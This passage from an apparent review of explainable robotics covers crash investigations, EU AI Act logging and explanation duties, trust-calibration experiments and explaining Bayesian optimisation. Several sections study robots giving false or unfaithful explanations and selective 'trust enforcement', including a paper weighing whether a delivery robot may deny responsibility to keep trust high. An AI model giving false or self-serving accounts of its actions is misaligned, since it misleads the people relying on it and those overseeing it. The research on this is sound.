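Other gaps in the evidence had nothing to do with learned models. Because of a communication delay, the data don't show whether the slowdown began before the operator took the wheel. Investigators used footage from a camera inside the car to learn where she had been looking. The forward video shows the pedestrian only in the last two seconds, but investigators who visited the road at the same time of night found visibility much better than in the video. They could not determine whether the pedestrian had misjudged the car's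 speed or expected it to brake.

The investigators also relied on Uber for much of their evidence. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the company supplied a summary of the data and a playback of the sensor readings. It also ran the sensor data from the crash through software from September 2018, and reported that this version would have recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the impact and started braking more than four seconds before it.

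This version contained many changes, so the result can't show which of them would have saved her. Running the original software with only the tracking history preserved would have tested more directly why it failed to predict her path.

### Two investigations in 2026

The NTSB (2026) reported on two fatal crashes, one in San Antonio and one in Philadelphia, in which a Ford using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles. BlueCruise allows hands-free driving under the driver's supervision. In both crashes, the recorded data showed no braking or steering by the driver or the system just before impact. This is consistent with the system never detecting the stationary vehicles, or with it detecting them and classifying them as irrelevant, and these two faults would need different repairs.

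The NTSB again identified the driver's failure to respond as the probable cause of the Philadelphia crash. The driver was impaired by alcohol, probably distracted by a phone, and relying too much on the automation. Ford's system contributed by allowing the car to travel about 27 mph over the limit in a work zone.

In a letter to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, the NTSB listed the lack of federal requirements for data recording as a safety issue. It also warned that manufacturers don't always find out about crashes they are supposed to report. The NTSB therefore recommended requiring both crash data recording and automatic crash notification.

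A decision can also depend on information from outside the vehicle. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) describes the NTSB's preliminary findings about a driverless Waymo car in Austin, Texas. On 12 January, the car stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and extended stop arms. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "Is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past the bus.

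An engineer might look for the whole fault in the car's perception unless she has a record of that exchange, which shows that the car had stopped correctly and then received false information from a person. She would next rerun the decision with the answer "Yes" to see whether the car stays where it is.

One wrong answer may not explain the other incidents. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported at least two dozen violations in Austin, at least four of them after a software update meant to fix the problem. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November 2026.

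### Logs, usable information and explanations

These investigations needed data, but nobody had to give the people involved an explanation. The law treats keeping logs, informing operators and explaining decisions as separate duties. Logs help manufacturers and authorities find out what happened. Information for operators helps them use and supervise the system. An explanation gives the affected person something she can understand and perhaps challenge. A warehouse robot could log every decision while giving its operator no usable display, and an injured worker might still have no right to an explanation of why it did not stop.

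The EU's 2024 AI Act imposes all three duties for systems it classifies as high-risk. In the Act, the provider is usually the company that develops the system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it.

- Article 12 requires a system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works.
- Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.
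- Article 13 requires the system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it properly. Its instructions must cover matters such as accuracy, known limitations and, where applicable, information that helps to explain the output.
- Article 14 requires effective human oversight. The people responsible must be able to understand the system's limitations, interpret its output, override it and stop it.
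- Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to clear and meaningful explanations of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

Article 12 doesn't require logs to include the reasons for a system's decisions. Article 86 comes closest to requiring an explanation, but it covers only decisions that a deployer makes using certain high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, such as those used for recruitment and worker management. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, so a robot's decision to stop in an aisle would not normally qualify. Even when Article 86 applies, an employer might satisfy it by explaining how much weight a score had in the decision, without explaining how a neural network calculated the score.

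The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law, changed the dates. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Articles 12, 13, 14 and 19 now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because of the product they belong to. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly.

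The postponement doesn't cover Article 86, which is in a different chapter and has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the rule that makes Annex III systems high-risk doesn't apply until December 2027, so it is doubtful whether anyone can rely on Article 86 before then.

### When a robot counts as high-risk

Under Article 6(1) of the EU AI Act, a robot's AI is high-risk if it meets two conditions. It must be a safety component of a product covered by one of the EU laws listed in Annex I, or be such a product itself. The product must also require a conformity assessment, in which a third party checks that it meets the legal requirements. Working near people does not by itself make a robot high-risk.

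The Machinery Regulation of 2023, which applies from January 2027, is the relevant product law for most robots. It requires outside assessment of safety functions that use machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". A learned detector that stops the warehouse robot when it detects people performs a safety function, but lawyers could dispute whether the detector is self-evolving if its weights stay fixed after training.

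It can also be hard to tell what counts as a safety component. The Omnibus defines a safety function as one intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Its introductory text excludes systems intended only for purposes such as automation or better performance. This suggests that a learned route planner intended only to shorten journeys would not qualify.

But the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also includes components whose failure endangers people. A planner that could send a heavy robot into a worker seems to fit this description. An end-to-end policy is harder to classify because the same network fetches pallets and avoids people.

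The AI Act's logging and transparency articles don't apply directly to robots that are high-risk as machinery. The Omnibus moved the Machinery Regulation to Section B of Annex I, and only a few of the Act's articles cover products in that section. Instead, the European Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect Articles 12, 13, 14 and 19, among others, but needn't reflect Article 86. The laws on approving road vehicles are also in Section B, so the Act's main requirements don't apply directly to driverless cars that are high-risk under those laws.

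The Machinery Regulation requires autonomous machinery with self-evolving behaviour to be able to record data on the safety-related decision-making of its software, and the data must be available for a year. These data are closer to a record of decisions than what Article 12 requires. But they are only for showing an authority that the machine meets the requirements, so the rule doesn't give an injured worker access to them.

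The same warehouse robot could be high-risk for another reason. Suppose the employer uses the robot's cameras to rate how quickly workers move out of its way, and gives warnings based on the ratings. Monitoring and evaluating workers is one of the uses listed in Annex III, so the Act would apply directly to the rating system. A worker might then have a right to an explanation of her warning, but still not of a collision with the robot.

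The Act excludes AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, so it does not apply to some laboratory robots.

### Whether TRACE satisfies the Act

Temel claims that TRACE's decision records satisfy Articles 12, 13 and 14, and describes autonomous robots in workplaces as high-risk. That description is too broad because classification depends on the AI's role or use. The paper appeared in February 2026, before the Omnibus removed machinery from the direct scope of these articles.

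The claim about Article 12 is the most plausible. A record of every decision, with its evidence and alternatives, contains more than the Article requires. But the log can't help anyone identify a hazard that the sensors missed, and a manufacturer has to show that a particular robot complies, not a simulated one.

Temel's plan to keep only summaries of routine decisions after 24 hours could conflict with the six-month minimum in Article 19. Whether a summary is enough would depend on what it leaves out.

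Article 13 requires that deployers know how accurate the robot is and when it is likely to fail, so high traceability alone doesn't satisfy it. Article 14 requires people to be able to intervene while the robot is operating, but an operator can't review ten decisions a second, and a record of why the robot kept moving doesn't give the operator a way to stop it. TRACE could supply some of the evidence for compliance, but Temel's results don't show that a robot using it would comply.

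### Event recorders in automated vehicles

The United Nations hosts an agreement under which countries adopt common vehicle regulations. The EU applies many of them, but the United States hasn't joined the agreement. UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, brake and accelerate a car within its lane on certain roads. It requires a recorder that stores the date and time of events such as these:

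- the driver or the system switches automated driving on or off
- the system asks the driver to take over
- an emergency manoeuvre begins or ends
- the car detects a collision
- the system has a serious failure

The recorder also stores a reason from a fixed list for some events. It might show that the system asked the driver to take over because of a fault, or that automated driving ended because the driver turned the wheel. These reasons help establish whether the driver or the system was driving, but don't explain why the software predicted that an object would stay still.

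UN Regulation No. 160 covers event data recorders, which save information about a car's movement and controls around the time of a crash, including speed and braking data for about five seconds before impact.

In Tempe, a recorder of the first kind would have shown that automated driving was on until the operator turned the wheel. One of the second kind would have shown the car's speed and the lack of hard braking. Neither would have stored the changing labels, which investigators obtained from data in Uber's own development system.

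### Which rules demand a reason

IEEE 7001, the voluntary standard that grades transparency separately for each group of people, sets more direct requirements for explanations. In the draft that Winfield and colleagues described, a robot reaches level 3 for users if it can explain its latest action on request, and level 4 if it can also answer questions about what it would do in a hypothetical situation. A robot can meet a lower level with documentation alone, so a claim to follow the standard means little unless it specifies the level and the group.

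| Rule | Main recipients | What it requires | Does it demand a reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12 and 19 | Providers, deployers and authorities | Event logs, kept for at least six months | No |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Deployers and human supervisors | Information on use and limitations, and the ability to intervene | Not for each action |
| AI Act, Article 86 | People affected by a decision | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision | Yes, for most uses in Annex III |
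| Machinery Regulation | Authorities | Data on safety-related decisions, kept for a year | No, though the data may contain one |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | Investigators and authorities | Times of important events | Only a category from a list |
| UN Regulation No. 160 | Crash investigators | Speed, braking and similar data | No |
| IEEE 7001 | Each group separately | Depends on the level | Yes, at higher levels for users |

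None of the legal rules in the table includes a test for whether a stated reason was the real one, so a log filled with template sentences could meet a requirement to record events. The IEEE draft is stricter because its definition of transparency rules out false reasons.

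## Trust, trustworthiness and the effect of explanations on reliance

Researchers often want robots to explain themselves so that people will trust them. Of the 62 papers on explainable robots and software agents that Anjomshoae and colleagues reviewed, 22 gave trust as a motive. But people can trust an untrustworthy robot, and an explanation can increase that misplaced trust. A better aim is for people to rely on a robot when it is right and not when it is wrong.

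### Trust and reliance

Trust is a person's belief that a robot will do what they need it to do. Researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. A robot is trustworthy if it does its job reliably and safely. Reliance is a person's behaviour. For example, a worker relies on a warehouse robot if she walks into an aisle because the robot has signalled that the way is clear. She might do this without trusting the robot, perhaps because her supervisor told her to follow its signals.

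Trust is calibrated if reliance rises and falls with the system's reliability, so that a worker relies more on a good robot than on a bad one. Ideally, she also relies less on the same robot in situations it handles badly, but she needs some sign that it may be wrong this time. Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, describe two kinds of miscalibrated reliance. Misuse is relying on a robot for a task the person would do better herself, and disuse is failing to rely on a robot for a task it would do better.

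Here is an invented example. The robot announces 100 times that an aisle is clear. It is right 90 times, and the other 10 times a forklift is coming. Each time, a worker either walks in or looks for herself first. The robot then starts adding a fluent explanation to every announcement, and her behaviour changes as follows:

| | Walks in | Looks first |
|---|---|---|
| Robot right (90 times) | 60 → 85 | 30 → 5 |
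| Robot wrong (10 times) | 3 → 9 | 7 → 1 |

With the explanations, she would probably report more trust in the robot on a questionnaire, and she makes the appropriate choice 86 times instead of 67. She avoids 25 unnecessary looks, each of which would have taken a few seconds, but she walks in front of a forklift nine times instead of three. The explanations have made her less safe, and measuring only her trust or her share of appropriate choices would not show this.

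### Following a robot that has already failed

People sometimes rely too much on a robot that explains nothing. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes how Paul Robinette and colleagues tested this in a mock fire. Each of 42 volunteers, most of them students, followed an "Emergency Guide Robot", controlled by a hidden researcher, to a meeting room. For some volunteers, the robot first went into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice. For several others, it stopped moving, and an experimenter said it had broken down.

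The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. The robot pointed to an exit at the back of the building instead of the marked door the volunteers had come in through. The volunteers followed the robot no matter how badly it had performed before. They questioned its directions only when it made obvious mistakes during the emergency itself, and even then some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

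The experiment measured reliance directly, which is a strength, but why the volunteers relied on the robot is less clear. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, the researchers suggested that volunteers may have known they weren't in danger, or may have followed the robot out of politeness or to complete the experiment.

Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, then tested whether explanations affect this kind of reliance. They used an online simulation in which a robot led people to a meeting room by a roundabout route. When an emergency began, a crowd ran one way and the robot pointed the other way. The researchers assigned 240 people to four groups, each with a different message from the robot, and compared them with a group from an earlier experiment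 that had received no message:

| The robot's message | Followed the robot |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| Asks the person to follow it | 22% |
| Adds "because I am a robot" | 25% |
| Adds "because I am an emergency robot" | 32% |
| Adds "because I know the closest exit" | 44% |

In one experiment, people followed a robot twice as often when it claimed to know the closest exit as when it simply asked them to follow. Giving the empty reason "because I am a robot" made no statistically significant difference, so the experiment doesn't show that any sentence with "because" in it is enough to get people to follow.

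The most persuasive message is also worrying, because it claimed there was a closer exit when both exits were equally far away. The robot had just led everyone on a detour, and people could not check the claim in the time they had. A second experiment with 120 people compared the short claim with a long explanation of how the robot knew the exits. The long explanation did not persuade more people, and it added about seven seconds to the evacuation.

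### A robot that opens medicine bottles

An explanation can improve calibration only if people learn something from it about what the robot can do. In *A tale of two explanations*, Edmonds, Gao and colleagues (2019) studied this with a robot that had learned to open medicine bottles from 64 human demonstrations. Its software included a planner, which had learned which sequences of actions open a bottle, such as push, twist and pull, and a force model, which predicted the next action from the forces on the gripper.

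The robot worked best when it combined the planner with the force model. Over five kinds of bottle, with 31 attempts at each, the planner alone and the force model alone did not differ significantly. But on the bottle with the most complex lock, which the robot had to pinch, the force model did better than the planner.

Edmonds and colleagues then divided 150 people into five groups. Everyone watched a video of the robot opening a bottle and another of it failing. Four groups also saw some form of explanation. Participants rated how far they trusted the robot to open a medicine bottle. They then watched a new attempt without any explanation and predicted each next action from a list of eight. Edmonds and colleagues report these averages:

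| Explanation | Trust, out of 100 | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7 | 48.1% |
| Text summary after the video | 70.1 | 59.3% |
| Live display of forces | 75.7 | 54.1% |
| Live display of planned steps | 81.9 | 64.1% |
| Both live displays | 82.6 | 64.4% |

Showing the robot's planned steps raised trust, and adding the forces made almost no further difference. The force display alone had no significant effect on trust or prediction, even though force information helped the robot most with the hardest bottle. Edmonds and colleagues conclude that developers should combine parts that people trust with parts that perform well.

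That advice treats higher trust as a goal. But all five groups judged the same robot and saw one success and one failure, so its ability can't explain why some groups trusted it more. Because the study doesn't compare the ratings with the robot's success rate, it is unclear whether an average of 72 or 83 was closer to the level of trust its performance justified.

People's predictions of the robot's actions are better evidence that the explanations taught them something. Edmonds and colleagues count these predictions as a second measure of trust because people trust what they can predict. But the text summary significantly improved predictions without raising trust, which suggests that the two are separate. Someone who can predict that a robot will fail to push down the cap has good reason not to rely on it.

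### Explanations from a faulty robot

Wang and colleagues measured trust, reliance and success together, and varied how good the robot was. In their online game, a robot scouts eight buildings in a town and tells a human teammate whether each is safe. The teammate then decides whether to put on protective gear, which takes time. If she enters a dangerous building without it, she dies and the mission starts again.

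One version of the robot was always right. Another had a faulty camera and sometimes missed armed gunmen. Each version either gave only its verdict, added how confident it was (for example, 78%), or added what each of its sensors had detected. Every participant played three missions with one of the six combinations. The analysis covers 140 people, in groups of 18 to 31:

| Robot and explanation | Trust, from 1 to 7 | Followed its advice | Correct decisions | Successful missions |
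|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty, none | 4.31 | 74.2% | 71.9% | 52.2% |
| Faulty, confidence | 6.15 | 84.6% | 91.9% | 97.1% |
| Faulty, sensor readings | 6.07 | 81.5% | 87.0% | 93.7% |
| Always right, none | 6.39 | 93.4% | 93.4% | 77.4% |
| Always right, confidence | 6.18 | 87.8% | 87.8% | 94.7% |
| Always right, sensor readings | 6.57 | 93.0% | 93.0% | 91.7% |

With the faulty robot, both kinds of explanation significantly improved trust, decisions and success. Wang and colleagues put the robot's error rate at 16.7%, so a teammate who always followed its advice would have been right about 83% of the time. People who saw the robot's confidence were right 92% of the time, so they must often have recognised when it was wrong, rather than simply obeying it more. People who got no explanation did worse than if they had always obeyed.

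In the questionnaire, however, people who received explanations reported trusting the faulty robot about as much as others trusted the one that never made a mistake. By that measure, the explanations obscured the difference between the two robots, even though people's decisions had improved. Wang and colleagues suggest that participants trusted the faulty robot more because the explanations made it more useful to them.

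The benefit depended on the explanations being true and on the type of fault. When the camera missed a gunman, the microphone might still pick up a hostile conversation, and this conflict lowered the robot's confidence. If every sensor had missed the gunman, the robot would have had high confidence in a wrong assessment. People who saw only the confidence figure also said they understood how the robot made decisions, although a percentage does not explain this and could not have shown them that the camera was faulty.

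### What happens when the explanation is false

Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, varied whether the explanation was true while keeping the robot's behaviour the same. They made simulated videos of a driverless car in situations such as a pedestrian stepping into the road or a lorry braking hard. The car always drove correctly and legally. Each situation had three versions:

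- The car correctly stated what it was doing and why.
- It correctly stated what it was doing but gave a false reason.
- It was wrong about both.

The 232 participants each saw nine situations in all three versions, in random order. After each video they rated their comfort in relying on the car, their satisfaction with the explanation and their confidence in the car's driving, and said whether they would rather take control. These are stated attitudes and preferences, since participants were not in the car and could not take control.

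False explanations lowered all four ratings, and the drop was larger when the car was wrong about both what it was doing and why. Mistakes with more serious implications also lowered the ratings more. The thesis *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025) reports that average confidence in the car's driving fell from 5.16 with true explanations to 3.68 with the smaller error and 2.84 with the larger one. The average preference for relying on the car, a yes-or-no choice rescaled to run from 1 to 10, fell from 3.65 to 2.43 and then 1.60. If 1 means no and 10 means yes, about 29%, 16% and 7% of the answers favoured relying on the car.

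The driving was identical, so whether the drop in confidence was an error of judgement depends on how the car produces its explanations. If the planner and the explanation use the same detections, a car that says it is braking for a cyclist when there is only a pedestrian may have a fault that will affect its driving elsewhere. If a separate language model writes the explanation afterwards, the driving could be sound. The participants couldn't know which kind of car they were watching, and a real passenger usually couldn't either.

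The experiment also made the false explanations easy to notice. People who know how to drive can see what is on the road, which is partly why Kaufman and colleagues chose driving. Participants also saw each situation with the true explanation, which probably made the false ones stand out more.

Many false explanations of a robot's actions would be hard to spot. If the warehouse robot stops for a forklift but says it stopped for the worker 1.5 m away, a bystander can confirm that the worker is there but not that the worker is the reason. Kaufman and colleagues cite work by Cabitza and colleagues in which non-experts tended to miss errors in explanations and believe the system anyway. So false explanations probably reduce people's trust in a robot when they can detect them and increase it when they can't. To test this, researchers would need to give people false explanations that seem as good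 as true ones, then count how often they rely on the robot when it is wrong.

### Trust as a target

Much recent work still mainly measures whether people trust the robot. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies of AI systems in general and found a correlation of about 0.20 between explainability and trust, which means that differences in explainability account for about 4% of the variation in trust. Two-thirds of the studies measured trust with surveys, so the correlation can't show whether the people who trusted a system more were right to do so.

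*Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026) reports that people who were more satisfied with a robot's explanations also trusted the robot more, in all three conditions it compared. Good explanations may create trust, or people who like a robot may rate it highly on every question.

Other researchers study how explanations restore trust after a robot disappoints someone. Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, had 38 people play a firefighting game with a robot teammate that at one point declined to help them immediately. Trust fell by a similar amount whether or not the robot gave a reason, but recovered better over time if it did. Restoring trust this way is sensible if the robot had a good reason to refuse, but would be a problem if the reason was bad.

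*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) estimates how people's trust changes between high and low after a delivery robot fails. If the robot explained at length what had gone wrong and what it was doing about it, high trust stayed high with a probability of 0.74, and low trust became high with a probability of 0.1. Shorter explanations were slightly better at keeping trust high but did not restore low trust. Denying responsibility also helped keep trust high, because people blamed something else for the failure. The paper says that designers may consider denial only if it doesn't manipulate the truth, which would rule it out when the robot had caused the failure.

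Atf and Lewis describe this difference with two terms from earlier work by Dwyer. "Trust enforcement" means presenting selected information to make people trust a system, and "trust empowerment" means giving people all the relevant information and letting them decide. A developer judged by questionnaire scores has an incentive to practise trust enforcement.

Questionnaires can also miss changes in trust. Rosenthal and Carter (2020), in *Impact of explanation on trust of a novel mobile robot*, had people supervise a robot while doing a second task. Explanations affected trust at first, but after several trials the people who had received them trusted the robot no more than the others did. These changes showed in the participants' behaviour but not in their survey answers. Because the effect faded, an experiment with a single short session could overstate the effect of explanations on someone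 who works next to the robot every day.

### Measuring whether people rely at the right time

Some recent studies of AI assistants measure appropriate reliance directly. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), a study of people who watch for cyberattacks on drones, records each operator's decision before and after she sees the system's output. It uses two scores for this:

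- Relative positive AI reliance covers cases where the person was wrong at first and the system was right. It is the share in which she switched to the right answer.
- Relative positive self-reliance covers cases where the person was right at first and the system was wrong. It is the share in which she kept her answer.

In the invented warehouse example, the explanations would have raised the first kind of score and lowered the second. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) found a similar pattern among people making decisions with an AI assistant. Interfaces that explained the assistant's advice increased both trust and over-reliance. People who trusted the assistant more, or found its explanations more useful, were better at accepting correct advice but worse at rejecting wrong advice, and the two effects cancelled out. People who actually understood which inputs mattered to the assistant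 did better overall, although they also over-relied on it somewhat.

People may treat the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence and not examine what it says. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites an experiment that reached this conclusion, and a neuroradiology study in which detailed, fluent explanations from GPT-4 led people to accept wrong recommendations. The paper proposes making users stop and answer a question, such as why the recommendation might be wrong. A worker doesn't have time to do this when a robot is coming towards her, though a radiologist may.

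Another possibility is to give explanations only to people who trust the system too little. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tests whether this reduces under-reliance without increasing over-reliance by as much. Using this approach with a robot would require software that can estimate a person's trust from her behaviour, and the robot would have to perform well enough to deserve more trust.

The content of the explanations may be why Wang's participants improved with them while users of other assistants became too trusting. Wang's robot reported low confidence or conflicting sensor readings when it was likely to be wrong. An explanation that only supports the robot's decision sounds just as convincing when the decision is wrong.

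### Whether a well-tested robot needs to explain itself

If explanations can mislead people, a manufacturer might prefer to test its robots thoroughly and leave explanations out. The argument for this has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People need an explanation of a robot's actions only to decide whether to rely on it.
2. That decision depends only on how often the robot fails and how much harm the failures do.
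3. Testing can establish both.
4. Therefore, once tests have shown that a robot is reliable enough, nobody needs an explanation.

People already treat many machines this way. Few passengers know how a lift's brakes work, but they are right to use the lift if inspectors have tested it. Wang's results offer some support, since explanations made no significant difference to people who worked with the robot that was always right. But those people found out after every building that the robot had been right, which is much better evidence than a manufacturer's test report.

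Wang's faulty robot is a counterexample to the second premise. Knowing that it was right 83% of the time would not have helped anyone identify the buildings it got wrong. When a robot makes noticeable mistakes, people need information about the particular case. This objection weakens as the robot improves, because people gain little from examining a thousand explanations to find one mistake.

The third premise runs into the problem of rare situations. If a robot passes *n* independent tests without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below *p* once

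$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05, \quad \text{or roughly} \quad n \ge \frac{3}{p}$$

To show that a warehouse robot fails to stop for fewer than 1 in 100,000 of the workers it meets, testers would need about 300,000 encounters without a failure. If 1 worker in 10,000 is kneeling behind a pallet, those tests would include only about 30 kneeling workers. By the same calculation, stopping for all 30 would show only that the robot fails to stop for fewer than about 10% of kneeling workers.

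Knowing how a robot decides can suggest what to test. Engineers can put kneeling dummies in an aisle and test that case separately, but only if they think of it. Uber's software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, and an engineer who read that rule could have foreseen trouble before a car encountered one. A learned policy has no such rule to read, but finding out what it responds to, such as reflective vests, can also suggest tests.

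Test results also apply only to the conditions tested. A warehouse may buy vests in a new colour, install brighter lamps or receive a software update. The manufacturer could repeat all 300,000 encounters after each change, but this would be expensive. If engineers knew what the policy relied on, they could judge which changes were likely to matter. They would need an explanation that was faithful to the policy, and a robot's written reasons may not be, because they may have little influence on what it does.

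The first premise leaves out responsibility. If a company has 1,000 robots that each pass 100 workers a day, a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 means that one robot a day, on average, will fail to stop for someone. Knowing that such failures are rare doesn't help an injured worker. She and the investigator need to know whether the sensors missed her or the planner failed to act on the detection, because different people may have to repair the fault and pay for it. Rudin's case for readable models starts from a similar point.

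A defender of the argument could reply that this calls for good records and access to the software after an accident, not for a robot that explains itself to everyone it meets. That seems right. The argument is strongest against giving an operator a reason for every action of a robot that is almost never wrong, especially if the reasons would make her less watchful. Engineers and investigators still need to be able to find out why the robot acted as it did.

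### Whether people hold machines to a higher standard

In 2019, the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues argued that demands for transparent algorithms often involve a double standard. People can't report the brain processes behind their decisions, and the reasons they give are sometimes rationalisations. Other people still accept explanations in terms of beliefs and goals, such as "I saw someone step out, so I braked". On this view, it is unfair to reject a machine because nobody can read its network when nobody can read a driver's brain either.

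The charge is persuasive when a robot would replace a person. A warehouse hires a forklift driver based on her licence and clean record. If tests showed that a robot injured a third as many people, insisting on the human driver because her reasons are easier to understand would mean accepting more injuries.

It is harder to say what an equal standard would require. If a plausible sentence about beliefs and goals is enough, a robot can meet the standard with text that had no effect on its movements. People's stated reasons can be false in the same way, but courts and employers check them against other evidence and how the person usually behaves.

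There are also good reasons to hold a robot to a higher standard than a human driver. Human drivers have similar eyesight and fears, so an examiner who sees a driver stop for a person in a yellow vest can assume the driver would also stop for someone in a grey coat. A neural network that passes the same test may have learned to stop only for the vest. A manufacturer may also install the same faulty policy in thousands of robots, whereas a driver with a dangerous habit works in only one warehouse at a time.

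Asking a robot for more explanation than a human driver can also take less effort, because engineers can rerun the robot's decision with altered inputs. Nobody can do this with a driver, so people can only believe or doubt her account.

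## Explaining why an autonomous laboratory chose an experiment

Many autonomous laboratories choose their experiments with a short formula, and decisions made this way are the easiest to rerun. The usual method is Bayesian optimisation, which *La Agente Óptima* (2026) describes as the algorithm of choice for many optimisation tasks in chemistry. Anyone with the formula's inputs can work out exactly why one experiment ranked above another, but those inputs come from a learned model and are harder to explain.

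### How Bayesian optimisation works

Bayesian optimisation suits experiments that are too slow or expensive to run in large numbers. Suppose a laboratory wants to know the temperature and speed at which a robot should coat a surface with a plastic film so that the film conducts electricity well. The process has four steps:

1. The robot makes a few films at settings spread over the whole range, and instruments measure them.
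2. Software fits a surrogate model to the results. For each untried combination of settings *x*, the model predicts a value μ(*x*) and an uncertainty σ(*x*).
3. An acquisition function turns these two numbers into a score, and the software picks the combination with the highest score.
4. The robot makes that film, the software adds the result to its data, and the process continues from step 2.

The surrogate is often a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar settings give similar results. A function called a kernel, *k*, measures the similarity, from 1 for identical settings to almost 0 for very different ones. In the simplest case, the laboratory has one exact result, $y_1$, at settings $x_1$. If the model started with a prediction of 0 and a variance of 1 everywhere, it now gives

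$$\mu(x) = k(x, x_1)\, y_1, \qquad \sigma^2(x) = 1 - k(x, x_1)^2$$

At settings with a similarity of 0.9, the model predicts 90% of the measured value. When there are several results, it predicts a weighted sum of them. The second formula doesn't include the measured value, so for a given kernel, the uncertainty depends on where the laboratory has measured, not on what it found.

A common acquisition function is the upper confidence bound:

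$$a(x) = \mu(x) + \lambda\,\sigma(x)$$

The exploration weight λ sets how much the laboratory values learning about unfamiliar settings compared with repeating what already seems to work.

### Why B and not A

Suppose the surrogate predicts that film A will score 0.80 with an uncertainty of 0.05, and film B 0.60 with an uncertainty of 0.30. The choice depends on λ:

| Exploration weight | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
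|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.825 | 0.750 | A |
| 0.8 | 0.840 | 0.840 | Tie |
| 1.0 | 0.850 | 0.900 | B |

The laboratory chooses B when 0.60 + 0.30λ is greater than 0.80 + 0.05λ, that is, when λ is above 0.8. If λ is 1 and a scientist asks why the laboratory made B rather than A, the exact answer is that B's predicted value is 0.20 lower than A's, but its greater uncertainty adds 0.25 more to its score. The laboratory would have made A if λ had been below 0.8, or if A's predicted value had been above 0.85.

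The acquisition function can score any candidate experiment a user asks about, whereas a robot's planner may never have evaluated the alternative in question. An explanation based on these scores is also faithful, because the scores determined the choice, but it is available only if someone saved them.

The explanation also has to specify the acquisition function. Another common acquisition function, expected improvement, is the average amount by which a candidate would beat the best result so far, counting any result that doesn't beat it as zero. Suppose the predictions for A and B follow normal distributions. If the best film so far scored 0.70, A has the higher expected improvement, 0.100 against 0.076. If the best film scored 0.78, B has the higher expected improvement, 0.051 against 0.032.

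None of this explains why the surrogate predicts 0.80 for A. The prediction might rest mainly on a false reading from one similar film with a faulty electrical contact. The arithmetic comparing A and B would still be correct, but it would use a wrong prediction for A. With a Gaussian process, an investigator can at least find out which earlier results had the most weight in the prediction and check those films. She would also have to ask whether the kernel's measure of their similarity to A is appropriate.

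Rodemann, Croppi and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Bayesian Optimization by Shapley Values Facilitates Human-AI Collaboration*, go further by dividing a candidate's score among its settings with Shapley values, the formula behind SHAP. Because the score is a sum, they can divide its two parts separately. For setting *j*,

$$\phi_j(\mu + \lambda\sigma) = \phi_j(\mu) + \lambda\,\phi_j(\sigma)$$

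This might show, for example, that most of B's extra uncertainty comes from its temperature, because the robot has made few films that hot.

Rodemann and colleagues tested whether this information helps a person decide when to overrule the optimiser. They used data from 15 people who had tried different settings of an exosuit, a wearable robot that supports the back. A second optimiser simulated the person making the decisions. For all 15, the simulated team that used Shapley values found better settings than both the optimiser alone and teams that intervened on other grounds. The improvement was statistically significant for 10.

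However, the simulated person started with 90 data points and the optimiser with three. When Rodemann and colleagues greatly reduced that head start, every team did worse than the optimiser alone. This kind of explanation probably helps only if the person knows something that the optimiser doesn't.

*Human-in-the-Loop Meta Bayesian Optimization for Fusion Energy and Scientific Applications* (2026) shows experts SHAP and LIME values so they can discard a candidate experiment if the influential settings conflict with what they know. This could catch a mistake in the surrogate model, but experts might also discard an experiment that would have proved them wrong.

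### Microscopy and the analysis of a whole run

In some laboratories, the surrogate contains a neural network. Liu, Ziatdinov and colleagues (2023) studied an early example in *Post-Experiment Forensics and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions in Explainable Autonomous Scanning Probe Microscopy*. A scanning probe microscope examines a surface with a very fine tip. Their sample was a film of lead titanate, made up of small regions, called domains, that differ in the direction of their electric polarisation. An overview scan shows the domains. A slower measurement varies the voltage at a single point and records a loop-shaped curve that shows how the polarisation switches. The software chooses which points to measure this way.

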